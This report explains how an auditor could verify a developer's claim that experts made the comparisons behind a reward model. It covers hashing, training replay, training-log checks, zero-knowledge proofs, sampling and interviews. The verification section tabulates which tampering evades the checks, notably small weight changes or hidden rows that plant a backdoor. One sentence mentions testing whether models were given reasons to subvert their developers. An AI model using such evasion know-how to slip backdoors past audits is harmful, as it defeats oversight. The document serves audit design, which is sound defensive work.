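A permanent record can conflict with workers' right under the GDPR to have their personal data erased. The conflict is sharpest for companies that store hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that is copied across many computers and hard to edit. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its final advice on the problem in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a salted hash of personal data is still personal data, and a company can't excuse itself by saying that deletion is technically impossible.

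The Board accepts that deleting the salt should break the link between the hash and the original data, if the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. But it advises against putting even hashed personal data on a blockchain, and suggests other tools where a blockchain's strong guarantees aren't necessary. Feedback data rarely seems to need those guarantees. The vendor can keep the row hashes itself and deposit only the root, which covers all 200,000 salted rows and is much less directly tied to any one worker.

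Suppose the cardiologist asks the vendor to delete all their data. The vendor erases the contents and salts of the cardiologist's 500 rows but keeps their hashes in the tree, so the root stays the same and the auditor can still check the other 199,500 rows. This works only if each row has its own salt. If the whole dataset shared one salt, keeping it would leave the cardiologist's rows open to guessing, and deleting it would make every row impossible to check. The developer must also erase its copies of the cardiologist's rows and salts, including backups.

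If each field has its own salt, the vendor may be able to erase only the pseudonym, the licence details and the written reason, and keep the winner, the critique and the time spent. This would satisfy the request only if the remaining fields could not identify the cardiologist.

A dishonest vendor could also delete 20,000 rows it regretted and falsely claim that 40 experts had asked for their data to be erased. The vendor should therefore have a third party confirm each request before erasing anything, and file a signed notice of each deletion that gives the date, the reason and the positions of the rows. If 40 requests arrived in the week after the audit was announced, the auditor would have reason to check whether the experts had really sent them.

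## Linking a dataset to the shipped reward model

The fictional developer could keep perfect records of its 150,000 comparisons, deposit the root hash with a third party, and then ship a reward model trained on something else. Hashes and signatures protect the dataset but contain no information about the model's weights. To link the dataset to the model, an auditor can repeat the training, check a detailed log of it, ask for a cryptographic proof, or look for traces of the data in the finished model. Repeating the training gives the clearest answer, and reward models take little enough compute to train that this is realistic.

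### Repeating the training run

In a replay, the auditor trains a new reward model from the developer's recorded inputs and compares it with the shipped one. The auditor needs:

- the base checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of the language model that the developer turned into a reward model
- the comparisons, their order and the number of passes through them
- the training code and settings, such as the learning rate and batch size
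- the random seeds, which can determine the starting values of the new layer that outputs the score
- the type of hardware and the software versions

Details missing from a record, such as the number of training passes through the comparisons, are hard to guess. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models while building *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the RewardBench test. Developers usually make one pass, but eight of the 18 leading models they list were trained for two.

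Even with complete records, two training runs rarely end with identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would get 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it worked from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step builds on the previous one, so these differences can grow. The replayed model's hash will therefore almost never match the shipped model's, and the auditor needs to compare the two models within a tolerance instead.

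Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure from earlier research. It divides the distance between the two sets of final weights by the average distance that the two runs moved from their common start:

error = |W_replay − W_reported| / average of |W_replay − W_start| and |W_reported − W_start|

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. No single threshold suits every model. Honest developers can fail the check if the threshold is too strict, and false claims can pass if it is too loose.

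The auditor can find a defensible threshold by experiment. For the fictional reward model, they could replay the claimed data five times, then train on alternative datasets that would make the claim false, such as all 200,000 original comparisons. If the five replays are within 0.03 of one another and every alternative is at least 0.2 away from them, a shipped model within 0.03 of the replays supports the claim. If the two groups overlap, the auditor can't settle that part of the claim by replay.

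Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this comparison. Malik and colleagues list two reward models that scored 60.0 and 59.1 despite having the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, presumably because their seeds differed. Wu's results show that an auditor who allowed for a one-point difference could also accept a model trained with a tenth of its labels reversed. Counting the pairs on which the two models prefer different responses is more sensitive than comparing their accuracy.

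### What a replay costs

Malik and colleagues report that each training pass took 64 GPU-hours for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 1,280 for one with 70 billion, mostly on NVIDIA H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one pass costs $192 for the smaller model and $3,840 for the larger. Five replays of the larger model would cost $19,200, which is less than 4% of the price of the data if the fictional developer paid $500,000 for its comparisons.

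The auditor has to repeat only the fine-tuning, because it starts from the finished base checkpoint. Replaying the base model's training would take far more compute. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, and the fictional comparisons contain only about one hundred-thousandth as much text as the EU form's example.

Choi and colleagues argue that full replays are impractical as a general policy, because a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. This objection is much weaker if the government replays only the training of reward models. An auditor may still be unable to buy the chips a developer used, especially if the developer designed them.

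### Checking a log of the training

For runs that are too large to repeat, Choi and colleagues propose a protocol they call proof of training data. The developer, or prover, hands over the dataset, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The auditor, or verifier, then works through five steps:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint matches the shipped model.
2. Hash the dataset to calculate the random seed, then use the seed to check the starting weights and the order of the data.
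3. For each segment between two checkpoints, sample about 1% of the rows and test whether the model learned them in that segment.
4. Look for sudden jumps in the weights or in the loss on held-out data.
5. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

The second step stops a developer from inventing a dataset to fit a finished model. The developer could otherwise design or reorder rows so that each training step pushed the weights towards that model. Changing one character in one row changes the seed and reshuffles the whole dataset, so the developer can't plan what the weights will be when training reaches a given row. For a reward model, the auditor would check the hash of the base checkpoint instead of random starting weights, and use the seed to derive the data order and the new scoring layer's starting weights.

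The third step uses the fact that a model usually fits a row best just after training on it, and the fit then gradually worsens. Choi and colleagues define memorisation of a row as the average loss on held-out rows minus the loss on that row. If the held-out average is 0.60 and the row's loss falls from 0.59 to 0.50 during segment 7, memorisation rises from 0.01 to 0.10. This rise would be evidence against a developer's claim to have used that row in segment 12, especially if hundreds of other rows showed the same pattern.

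Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and on public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any segments that the auditor retrained.

| What a dishonest developer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Joins two runs and hides the early data of the second | Caught, because the weights jump and the model has no memory of earlier segments |
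| Hides the jump behind artificial checkpoints that average the two runs | Caught, because these checkpoints don't show memorisation of their claimed data |
| Skips some of the claimed rows | Flagged, even when only 5% of a segment was missing |
| Adds undisclosed rows to a segment | Retraining caught 5% extra computer code and 50% extra ordinary text; the memorisation test missed both |
| Adds a modest number of rows to a few segments | Not reliably caught |
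| Makes very small changes to the weights, for example to plant a backdoor | Not caught |
| Reports false settings to disguise a large change | Untested, but could work |

The audit can miss added data partly because the auditor retrains only a few segments. Suppose a run has 18 segments and the auditor retrains three at random. If the developer added data to nine segments, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, but if the developer altered only one, the chance falls to 17%. For most reward models, the auditor can feasibly retrain all 18 segments, and will then miss only changes too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

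The protocol also suits reward models because the developer has the comparisons before training starts. It can handle batches that arrive one after another, such as a vendor's weekly deliveries, if each batch is large enough and gets its own seed. It doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows, because the assistant generates its training responses during training and nobody can hash them in advance. Choi and colleagues call their tests an "opening proposal", and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

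### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay and log checking both require the developer to show the auditor its data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it lets the developer prove a statement to the auditor without revealing the private information behind it. Two systems from 2025 apply such proofs to fine-tuning, but they prove very different things.

| | Akgül and colleagues | Namazi and colleagues |
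|---|---|---|
| What the system proves | Each update followed the declared method, using rows from the committed dataset | The developer holds signed metadata for a dataset, and calculated the change in the weights correctly |
| What the team tested | Small trainable additions (LoRA, rank 4 to 16) and texts of up to 4,096 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples |
| Time to create the proof | 16.8 seconds per training step at rank 8, 31.2 at rank 16 | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in two tables, 122 seconds in a third |
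| Time to check it | 0.18 seconds for the whole run | 0.4 to 1.5 seconds |
| Main assumptions | Sound cryptography; commitments lodged before training; small approximation errors are acceptable | Sound cryptography; an honest authority that signs the datasets |

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, proves much more about training. The developer first commits to the dataset, the starting model and the training settings. For each step, the developer proves that it drew the rows from the committed dataset and updated the weights as declared. Each proof contains the hashes of the model before and after the step, so if the developer left out a step, the hashes in consecutive proofs wouldn't match. The system combines the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes.

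The amount of computation is manageable because the system covers only LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With batches of 64, the fictional developer would need 2,344 training steps for its 150,000 comparisons. At 16.8 seconds per step, the proofs would take about 11 hours on a server with two to four large GPUs. This estimate assumes that a comparison takes no longer than one of the instruction examples in the tests. Akgül and colleagues describe how to adapt the system to preference losses, but their reported results are for ordinary instruction training. Proving an update to all of the weights would take much more computation.

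The timings also deserve some caution, because Akgül and colleagues specify the adapters, data and hardware in their experimental setup, but not the size of the base model. Namazi and colleagues list 620 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves only that a language model computed its output correctly. Proving a training step should be harder, since it also involves calculating and applying the update. A small base model could explain much of the difference in timings, so a developer should run its own test before promising such a proof.

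The system can prove that training stayed within a limit for each category of row without revealing the rows, which could be particularly useful for feedback data. If the dataset marked every label's origin, the developer could set a limit of zero for AI labels and prove that it had used none, though the proof would depend on those marks being accurate.

ZKPROV, from Namazi and colleagues, is designed for cases such as a hospital that wants a model to answer from the hospital's records. The hospital signs a short description of its dataset, including the dataset's root. The developer fine-tunes a model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and calculates a fingerprint of the difference using random numbers tied to the signed description. ZKPROV then proves that the signature is valid and that the subtraction and fingerprint are correct.

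ZKPROV doesn't prove that the developer carried out the training correctly, which Namazi and colleagues deliberately leave out to save computation. They still say that a valid proof shows the claimed data influenced the model, but the checks they describe don't seem to support that conclusion. Suppose an audit firm signed the fictional dataset, and the developer then trained on a chatbot's labels instead. The developer would still have a valid signature and could still subtract one set of weights from the other and calculate the fingerprint, so every check would pass. The paper's formal definition of a forgery covers a developer who uses metadata that the authority never signed, but not one who has a signed dataset and ignores it.

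Trusted hardware, which Atlas also uses, is an alternative or addition that needs less computation. The processor can sign a statement that the approved training program ran without modification. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this added 3–6% to the running time. The auditor has to accept some risk from attacks that extract secrets by observing the chip's behaviour.

### Traces in the finished model

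A membership test uses a model's weights to estimate whether particular rows helped train it. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models with their earlier checkpoints to see whether training had changed their success or behaviour on particular prompts. The test ranked a training prompt above an unused one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did worse on prompts the earlier checkpoint could already solve. These models learned from checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to reward models. Liu and colleagues also describe PREMIA, a test for comparisons that measures how far training shifted an assistant towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. An error rate of one in five is too high to judge a single row, but an average over thousands of rows could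 be informative if the auditor has similar rows that the developer never received. The fictional vendor could provide these by holding back 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons before delivery.

### Ruling out other data

An auditor can more easily show that the claimed data trained a model than that no other data did. If the fictional reward model fits a random sample of the experts' comparisons unusually well, those comparisons probably helped train it. But the auditor can't run the same test on hidden data without knowing what those data are.

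A full replay is better at detecting hidden data because that data would normally move the shipped weights away from the replayed ones. The auditor can measure how much hidden data could go undetected by adding 100, 500 and 2,500 extra rows to separate replays. If 500 rows produce a clear difference but 100 don't, the auditor can report that the developer probably added fewer than 500 rows of that kind. A hundred extra comparisons would hardly affect the claim that experts made 150,000, but they could matter a great deal if somebody designed them to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

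Even a perfect replay can't detect data that influenced the choice between finished models. Developers often train several reward models and keep the best one. Suppose the fictional developer trained 50 on the experts' comparisons and shipped the one that agreed most often with a chatbot on a private test. The chatbot's labels would have determined which model shipped, but none of them would appear in the training data, and a replay of the winning run would still match. The lineage record should therefore list the rejected runs and the data used to compare all the runs.

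Public benchmarks can also introduce AI judgments. For RewardBench 2's factuality questions, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude to sort accurate answers from inaccurate ones, then checked a sample by hand. This method is sensible, but a developer who uses the benchmark to select a reward model can't say that only human judgments shaped the result.

A claim that only experts trained the reward model is therefore much harder to support than a claim that experts made 150,000 of the comparisons. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also lists as an open problem how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset. Most developers would do better to leave out "only" and name the dataset, the base model and the test they used for selection.

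### What the base model brings with it

Other data is most likely to enter through the base checkpoint, because it is already biased toward some responses before the first expert comparison. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked that model's responses higher than other reward models did. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data.

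The base also affects the reward model's quality. Among reward models trained on the same mixture of comparisons, the best one built on the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, while the best one built on the instruction-trained version averaged 72.8. The same choices by the experts in the fictional project could therefore produce a noticeably different reward model if the developer started from a different base.

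An assistant used as the base may also have been trained on earlier feedback. One of the bases in the experiment, Tulu 3 8B DPO, had already been trained on about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. If the fictional developer started from that checkpoint, it could truthfully say that experts made every comparison in its own dataset, but the reward model would probably keep some of GPT-4o's preferences. A hash of the base lets an auditor confirm which checkpoint the developer used, but the lineage record also needs to include how the base was trained, or at least note that the developer doesn't know.

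### From the reward model to the assistant

An auditor also needs to know whether this reward model trained the assistant that people use. A developer might publish its highest-scoring reward model but train its assistant with another, because the model with the best test score may not produce the best assistant. Malik and colleagues trained assistants from a Tulu checkpoint that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Good reward models from the same family, trained on similar prompts, raised the average to around 60. Reward models built on Llama's instruction-trained version had higher RewardBench 2 scores but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

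Replaying the assistant's training takes a lot of compute. Each of those reinforcement-learning runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, 12 times as much as one pass of training for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A replay is also unlikely to give a close match, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word of a response, which changes the words after it and the score.

Checking saved scores is much less work. During training, the developer can log a sample of the assistant's responses with their scores and the reward model's hash. The auditor later runs the same responses through the audited reward model. If 2,000 scores match apart from rounding, that model almost certainly produced them. The developer should deposit a hash of the log each day so that it can't later rescore the responses with a more presentable reward model.

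The right records depend on how the comparisons reached the assistant:

| Route | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model scored responses during training | Its hash, with sampled responses and scores | Whether the scores match |
| Several reward models or programs supplied scores | Every version, and the formula that combined the scores | How often the best response changes without the audited model |
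| The reward model chose example answers for training | All candidates and their scores | Whether the developer kept the highest-scoring ones |
| The reward model picks among answers in the live product | The product's settings and the model's hash | Whether it picks the same answers in a test |
| The comparisons trained the assistant directly | The comparisons, their order and the reference model | Whether a replay matches the assistant |
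| The assistant learned from specialised teachers | The lineage of each teacher | The route from the comparisons to each teacher |

When several rewards are combined, the formula alone may not show how much each one affects the ranking of responses. Suppose a program that checks the final answer supplies 90% of the total reward and the reward model supplies 10%. On an easy maths problem, every response may pass the check, so the reward model determines which one ranks highest, while on a hard problem the program may determine almost the whole ranking. The auditor can measure the reward model's influence by ranking the saved responses with and without it. If the top response changes on only 2% of prompts, the experts' comparisons probably had little influence at that stage, however many the developer collected.

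Reward models can also change during training, because developers sometimes collect new comparisons of the improved assistant's responses and retrain the reward model on them. The log should give the reward model's current hash at every step. In a pipeline like DeepSeek's, the model being trained also judges the responses, so the judge changes too, and developers need to save the judging instructions and checkpoints of that model.

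Direct preference optimisation is easier to audit because the developer trains the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons. An auditor could apply either replay or Choi and colleagues' protocol to the assistant itself. The auditor still needs to ask which method the developer used, because assistants trained with either method can perform almost equally well. Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3 on Malik and colleagues' nine tasks, and their best assistant trained with a reward model averaged 60.7.

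The last link is the copy of the assistant that answers users. If the developer offers it only through a website, outsiders can't hash the weights, so the auditor needs permission to hash the files that the developer's servers load. The developer may later replace those files, so the auditor's finding should name the version and the date.

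## Auditing a claim about feedback step by step

An auditor can test every part of the fictional developer's claim in one pass by starting from the assistant that answers users. If the auditor starts from the vendor's files, they could spend weeks confirming careful work by real experts, even if that work never reached the product.

### From the deployed assistant to the workers

The auditor works backwards through seven steps:

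1. Hash the assistant's files on the developer's servers and look up the hash in the release records, which should name the reward model.
2. Run saved responses through that reward model to confirm that it gave the scores logged during the assistant's training.
3. Replay the reward model's training on the 150,000 rows.
4. Rerun the developer's filter on the 200,000 delivered rows, confirm that it leaves the same 150,000, and look for what the other 50,000 had in common.
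5. Confirm that the delivered file matches the hash the vendor signed and deposited with a third party.
6. Trace a sample of rows to the vendor's task logs, licence checks and payments.
7. Interview a sample of the experts and ask them to repeat some of their judgments.

The first five steps are mostly automated. The last two take people's time, so the auditor has to choose a sample, and should do so only after both companies have handed over their files. If the vendor knew in advance which 300 rows the auditor would trace, it could tidy up only those.

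A failure at one step limits what the auditor can conclude from later steps. If the replay produces a clearly different model, the auditor might still confirm that 400 experts did the work, but could no longer say that their work trained the reward model.

### Testing in both directions

Financial auditors test accounts in two directions. To find invented sales, they pick entries in the ledger and look for the invoices behind them, which they call vouching. To find hidden debts, they pick invoices and check that they appear in the ledger, which they call tracing. Vouching every entry in the ledger would still miss a debt that nobody had entered.

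Feedback data needs both tests for the same reason. If the vendor's reviewers had secretly deleted 30,000 of 230,000 comparisons before delivery, an auditor working back from the dataset would find nothing wrong, however many rows they checked.

To find the gap, the auditor picks tasks from the platform's assignment log and traces each one forward. Each task should appear in the training file, the developer's discards or the vendor's recorded rejections. The 30,000 deleted comparisons are 13% of the total, so a random sample of 22 tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

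The vendor might also have deleted the tasks from its log, so the auditor should draw part of the forward sample from records the vendor doesn't control, such as the experts' own emails about completed or rejected tasks. A payment processor's records are another option, but they would miss the deleted comparisons if the vendor paid only for accepted work.

### How many rows to check

If a share p of the rows is false, the chance that n randomly chosen rows include no false ones is

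(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the rows are false, the chance that a random sample of 299 contains none of them is about 0.99^299, or 0.0495. A sample of that size would therefore detect a false-row rate of 1% or more at least 95% of the time, provided that every false row fails the check. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 299 rows would also be enough for 15 million comparisons.

Real checks miss things. If a check exposes only a share s of false rows, the auditor has to replace p with s × p, and the sample grows:

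| Share of false rows to rule out | False rows that the check exposes | Rows to check, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | 30% | 199 |
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | 30% | 998 |

The auditor should decide how many rows to check before starting. If one of 299 rows fails a perfect check, the sample supports only the conclusion that fewer than about 1.6% of rows are false. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still conclude that fewer than 1% are false should plan to check 473.

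It's hard to know what share of false rows a check catches. Clinical researchers have long checked trial data against hospital records, but *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles on the quality of this work and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. An auditor of feedback data could estimate the share by having an outsider plant 50 invented rows with plausible paperwork. If the reviewers caught 15, the estimate would be 30%. With only 50 planted rows, though, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 18%, and the auditor would then need about 1,700 rows instead of 998.

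An auditor can't detect falsehoods that leave no trace in the vendor's records, however large the sample. For example, an expert might copy a choice from a chatbot slowly enough that the time spent looks normal.

Checking random rows is also a poor way to find one bad worker. Suppose one expert fabricated all 500 of their comparisons. If the filter removed rows evenly, 375 of them would remain among the 150,000, or 0.25%. Even if every check were perfect, a random sample of 299 rows would catch at least one fabricated comparison only about 53% of the time.

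A better plan is to check one row from each of the 400 experts. A perfect check would certainly catch the fabricator, and the sample would still be large enough to rule out 1% if the experts have similar numbers of rows left. If the check exposes only 30% of false rows, the auditor would need nine rows from each expert, or 3,600 in total, for a 96% chance of catching this one person. The 96% figure assumes that each check has an independent chance of success, but somebody who fools the auditor once can probably do it again in the same way.

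The auditor should therefore also compare whole accounts, using software to look for unusual working times, gold-task scores or payments. Clinical trials use a similar method called central statistical monitoring, in which analysts look for odd patterns across all the hospitals in a trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, reports that this monitoring improves several measures of data quality. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways of choosing which hospitals to visit.

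### Following up with the experts

Suppose the auditor checks one row per expert, and four rows fail because their written reasons closely match reasons submitted from other accounts. The vendor paid all four accounts through the same wallet, which also received the pay for eight accounts that had passed. The twelve accounts made 6,000 comparisons, and about 4,500 of these are in the training data, making up 3% of it. Counting only the failed rows would have understated the problem, because the check caught only four of the twelve accounts.

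The shared wallet could have an innocent explanation. For example, it might belong to a small agency that pays twelve real doctors. The auditor should reach the doctors using contact details from the public medical register, because the phone numbers in the vendor's files might belong to whoever runs the accounts.

The auditor can also watch experts repeat their judgments. One changed answer means little, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed theirs too, but a change across many answers can suggest copying. Suppose an expert's original choices matched a chatbot's on 95 of 100 comparisons, but only 70 matched when the expert judged the same comparisons again under observation. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The expert may have learned something in the meantime, but copying is more likely.

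If 20 of the 400 experts regularly copied a chatbot, a random group of 55 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At four minutes per comparison, having 55 experts repeat 100 comparisons each would take about 367 hours. To have the same chance of including one particular expert, the auditor would have to invite 380 of the 400, so random invitations are practical only for finding a common problem.

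Some experts will refuse or be impossible to find. The auditor should count them as unresolved and not replace them with more willing colleagues, because people who cheated have the most reason to stay away. Rows with missing paperwork should also count as unresolved. In a cancer trial described in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, monitors couldn't retrieve the notes of 12 out of 456 patients. If the same share of 299 rows had no vendor records, about eight would be untraceable, and an auditor who left them out could no longer claim to have ruled out a 1% rate.

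Interviews are most useful for learning what the files don't record, such as whether a supervisor discouraged experts from disagreeing with the critic, or whether colleagues shared tips about chatbots. The auditor should include experts whom the vendor dismissed, and nobody from the vendor should choose the interviewees or listen in.

### What the evidence is worth if somebody lies

Each part of the claim depends on different evidence, and a lie does more damage to some parts than to others.

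| Part of the claim | Supporting evidence | What could fake it | What remains if one company lies | What remains if both collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Licence checks, payments, observed judgments | Rented accounts | Medical register, payment processor, experts | The same outside sources |
| Protocol | Dated instructions, task times, reconciliation of paid hours | Backdated instructions or edited logs | The other company's copy | Experts' own copies and memories |
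| Assistance | Interface logs, randomly hidden critiques, observed judgments | A chatbot on a phone | Observed judgments, interviews | Observed judgments, interviews |
| Judgments kept | Merkle proofs, manifests, forward tests | Deleting rows before anyone hashes them | The other company's files and signed hashes | Hashes deposited earlier, experts' own records |
| Model trained | Replay, saved scores | A few hidden rows, or a biased choice between finished models | Replay, because the auditor runs it | Replay |

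The evidence about assistance is the weakest because it can be wrong even if both companies are honest. The evidence about the model is the hardest for the two companies to fake together, since the vendor has little part in training and the auditor can repeat the calculation. But if they invented the dataset before training, repeating the calculation would confirm only that the developer trained on it.

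The companies could try to corrupt the outside sources too, but they would need help from a payment processor, the third party that stores the hashes, and many of the 400 experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. The fictional auditor should therefore report which kinds of lie the tests could have caught instead of certifying that nobody lied.

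### What clinical trials learned from checking sources

Clinical researchers have much more experience with this kind of audit. In source-data verification, monitors compare a trial's database with original records such as hospital notes. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (2008) reports an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields in published audits that compared databases with the forms researchers had filled in, and 976 in studies that went back to the original source. The second group consisted mostly of patient registries, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a roughly 70-fold difference is hard to dismiss. Comparing a developer's file only with the vendor's delivery is like comparing a trial's database only with the forms.

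Checking all data against its source can be extremely expensive. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 drug trial that collected data through short daily checklists, without source verification. After the researchers had closed every treatment group, a government funder asked them to verify a large part of the data. Monitors checked 340,532 fields and changed 1,234 of them (0.36%). The corrections changed nine patients' recovery dates and added two unrecorded medical problems, but none of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or $18 per field and $4,862 per error.

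Abbasi and colleagues ran the trial themselves, and hospitals helped choose which patients the monitors checked, so the 0.36% error rate may be too low for the rest of the data. That rate also comes from a trial designed for accurate recording. A vendor with poor records might have many more errors.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence for sampling, because the researchers randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 trials to one of two kinds of monitoring. In one group, monitors verified all the data for every patient. In the other, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other important data for only a sample. Independent auditors later found at least one major problem in 996 of 1,618 patients' files, with no marked difference between the groups,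 although full verification took 2.7 times as long on site.

The study excluded high-risk trials, so it only weakly supports light checks on a vendor whose workers may be renting out accounts. It does support spending less time checking ordinary rows and more time looking for systematic problems.

A trial monitor can also check data against independent records, since a hospital would have recorded a patient's blood test even without the trial. For feedback data, the only original record of a comparison is usually the platform's own log, so the auditor needs to check it against payment records, outside registers and interviews.

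### The minimum records to keep

The audit depends on a fairly short list of records:

| Who keeps them | Records | What the auditor needs them for |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling platform | Account code, instruction version, prompt, responses, choice, critique, critic version, reported assistance and times for each judgment | To reconstruct what the expert saw and did |
| Vendor | Licence checks, task assignments, payments, rejected work, and dismissals with reasons | To find the people and any missing judgments |
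| Developer | The delivered file, discarded rows, and a manifest for each change | To test the filter |
| Developer | Base model's hash, training code and settings, seeds, rejected runs, and a sample of scores from the assistant's training | To link the rows to the product |
| Third party | A dated receipt for the hash of each delivery | To detect later changes |
| Independent keyholder | The table that links account codes to names | To count people without exposing them |

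At 5 kilobytes per row, all 200,000 judgments would take about a gigabyte, so storage is a poor reason to discard them. The list leaves out screen recordings, repeated face scans and cursor movements because the audit doesn't need them. It also leaves out who chose the developer's objectives and how the developer selected its prompts. Chalkidis asks about both, and a dated page of prose could record the answers.

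If a developer makes only one change to its current practice, it should keep the discarded rows. Nobody can test a filter without them, and they are easily lost because they have no further use in training.

### Cost, delay and paperwork

The cost objection holds for checking every row. The fictional schema has twelve fields, so at the COVID-19 trial's rate of $18 per field, verifying all 200,000 rows would cost $43.2 million, 86 times the $500,000 the developer might have paid for the comparisons. Checking one row from each expert instead would cost $86,400. Paying 55 experts $100 an hour to repeat judgments would add about $37,000, and five replays of a large reward model about $19,000. These three checks would cost roughly $142,000 in total, or 28% of the price of the data, before the auditor's fees for planning and writing the report.

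That is still a lot of money for a small developer. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the trial's rate included travel and meetings, and software can check many of the twelve fields. A developer could also make a more modest claim. Ruling out a 5% rate of false rows with a perfect check takes only 59 rows, or about $12,700 at the same rate per row. Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that source verification accounts for 25–40% of the cost of clinical trials.

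Delay is a weaker objection if the platform records everything automatically. The developer can train the reward model while the auditor traces rows, and only the public claim has to wait for the result. The objection is stronger for developers who retrain every few weeks, since the product could change before each audit ended. They could have the auditor examine the shared process once, then test a few randomly chosen models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when these no longer hold, so a new vendor or filter would trigger another check.

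The hardest objection to answer is that an audit could certify paperwork instead of good oversight. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to inspect rather than what matters most for risk. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* covers clinical monitoring of 43 studies at a Swiss hospital, where 46.2% of the monitors' 2,961 findings were administrative. But another 49.1% concerned patients' rights, so the monitors weren't only correcting forms.

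Even with perfect records, oversight in the fictional project could be poor. All 400 experts could be real and read every critique, yet approve whatever the critic preferred. To check, the developer could plant 200 critiques that recommend a clearly worse response and record how often the experts reject the advice. Rejecting 190 would show that their oversight is useful. If they rejected only 60, the claim about who made the comparisons might still be true, but it would be no reason to trust the oversight.

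Brosteanu and colleagues similarly conclude that no monitoring strategy can make up for a badly designed trial. Provenance records can't make up for a bad feedback protocol either, but without them an auditor couldn't tell whether the experts who failed the test were the people who had trained the reward model.

### Who could carry out this audit

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work within their organisations, which could make such an audit easier to arrange. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggests building this work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. An audit of a feedback claim would fit that approach well.

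In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so that the team can assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. Feedback records could fall under safety practices if METR decided to examine them, but checking who labelled the data would be a different task from METR's risk assessments.

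*Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may receive "training and evaluation data" when their work needs it. Apollo Research will see relevant training data while testing whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers. That data might include human comparisons, but none of the four claims Apollo Research will test concerns who made those comparisons. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which is less closely related to feedback data.

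The terms would also make it difficult to interview workers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. In a feedback audit, most of the important witnesses would work for vendors, so the auditor would also need the vendors' agreement.

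Payment and secrecy are also problems. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic redacted parts of a METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A feedback audit should need fewer redactions, because the number of real experts and the share of failed checks reveal little about how to build a model.

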